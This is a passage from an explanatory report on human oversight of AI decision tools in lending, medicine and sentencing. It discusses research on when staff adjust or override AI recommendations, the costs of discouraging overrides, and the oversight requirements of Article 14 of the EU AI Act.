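When the answer is a number, such as a credit limit or a sample size, people can adjust the tool's recommendation rather than accept or reject it outright. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of lenders on a credit-scoring platform a slider to adjust the machine's score. According to Chen and colleagues, this extra discretion reduced credit risk on average. The lenders were extending trade credit, which is usually short-term, so the result may not apply to longer loans or other professions.

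The case for limiting adjustments is inferred from the results of the Chinese loan officers. They did worse than the AI on average because of a few large losses, and a limit might have prevented the worst of these. But officers who increased loan amounts more also tended to add more profit, and a strict limit would have blocked some of those gains. Requiring a second person to approve large adjustments would still leave them possible.

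People also have to know what to adjust for, and telling them may not be enough. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish physicians judged whether fictional patients had a urinary tract infection. They changed their minds 41% less in response to an AI prediction than to an equally accurate urine test, and about a third largely ignored the AI. When they saw both results, they gave the urine test almost as much weight even after learning that the AI's prediction already included it, so they counted the same evidence twice.

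An organisation could instead give some cases to the tool and others to people. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists in their experiment. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident but did harm when it was uncertain. From these results, the researchers calculated that it would be best to leave most cases to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist. This division of work is an inference from the experiment, and some laws on human oversight may not allow it.

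### What is lost when overriding becomes costly

Discouraging overrides reduces good ones along with bad ones. Suppose a new rule cuts the 100 overrides in the worked example to 20, without changing the share that are right. If 30% are right, the rule reduces the loss from 40 correct answers to eight, but if 70% are right, it reduces the gain from 40 to eight. Without outcome records, the organisation won't know whether the rule helped or hurt.

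A tool can also become less accurate. Suppose a change in the economy lowers its accuracy from 90% to 70%. Staff who notice might override it in 250 of 1,000 cases and be right in 175 of them, which would bring the number of correct decisions to 800. If a rule limits them to 100 overrides and they are right in 70, the number is only 740. The limit also deprives the organisation of a warning, because a sudden rise in overrides is often visible months before the outcomes are. The Chinese lender, which had relied on its AI alone until mid-2023, brought loan officers back partly because a legal cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject too many applicants.

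Staff do sometimes catch a tool's failures. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This is some evidence that a modest hurdle need not stop staff from overriding a tool when it is wrong. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations.

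Overrides can make decisions fairer or less fair. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a sentencing tool in Virginia would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it, but judges reduced that harm by departing from it. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial disparities. An organisation should therefore check how accurate overrides are and who gains and loses from them.

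For these reasons, an organisation should not set a target for how many of the tool's recommendations staff accept. It should let staff override the tool without penalty when they record a relevant fact, and investigate when the override rate changes sharply. This advice is inferred.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In the version of 27 July 2026, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, it requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The measures must be proportionate to the risks. Some are for the provider to build into the system, and others are for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

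- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article names overreliance as a danger but not underreliance. It also protects the power to override without requiring anyone to show that overrides improve decisions. Asking for a short reason when someone disagrees with the tool therefore seems acceptable, because the person can still override it. Cutting someone's pay for every override would be harder to defend, since few people would use a power that costs them money each time. These are inferences, because the article does not mention pay or written reasons.

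American courts have relied on human discretion too. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes rulings in Indiana and Wisconsin that allowed risk scores in sentencing on the condition that judges stay free to decide how much weight to give them. Pressing judges to follow the scores would undermine the courts' reason for allowing them.

People who can override an AI tool may still fail to notice when they should. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, physicians worked with an AI that wrongly classified fictional patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians had the information they needed to detect the mistake, but they trusted the AI's classifications. In one of the two experiments, the treatment did not work at all, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

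An organisation can check whether staff notice the tool's errors by occasionally giving them test cases in which it knows the tool's recommendation is wrong. The share they catch would show whether human review works, even when real errors are too rare to measure. This suggestion is inferred from the evidence. The organisation would have to make sure that no test case affected a real client, patient or defendant.
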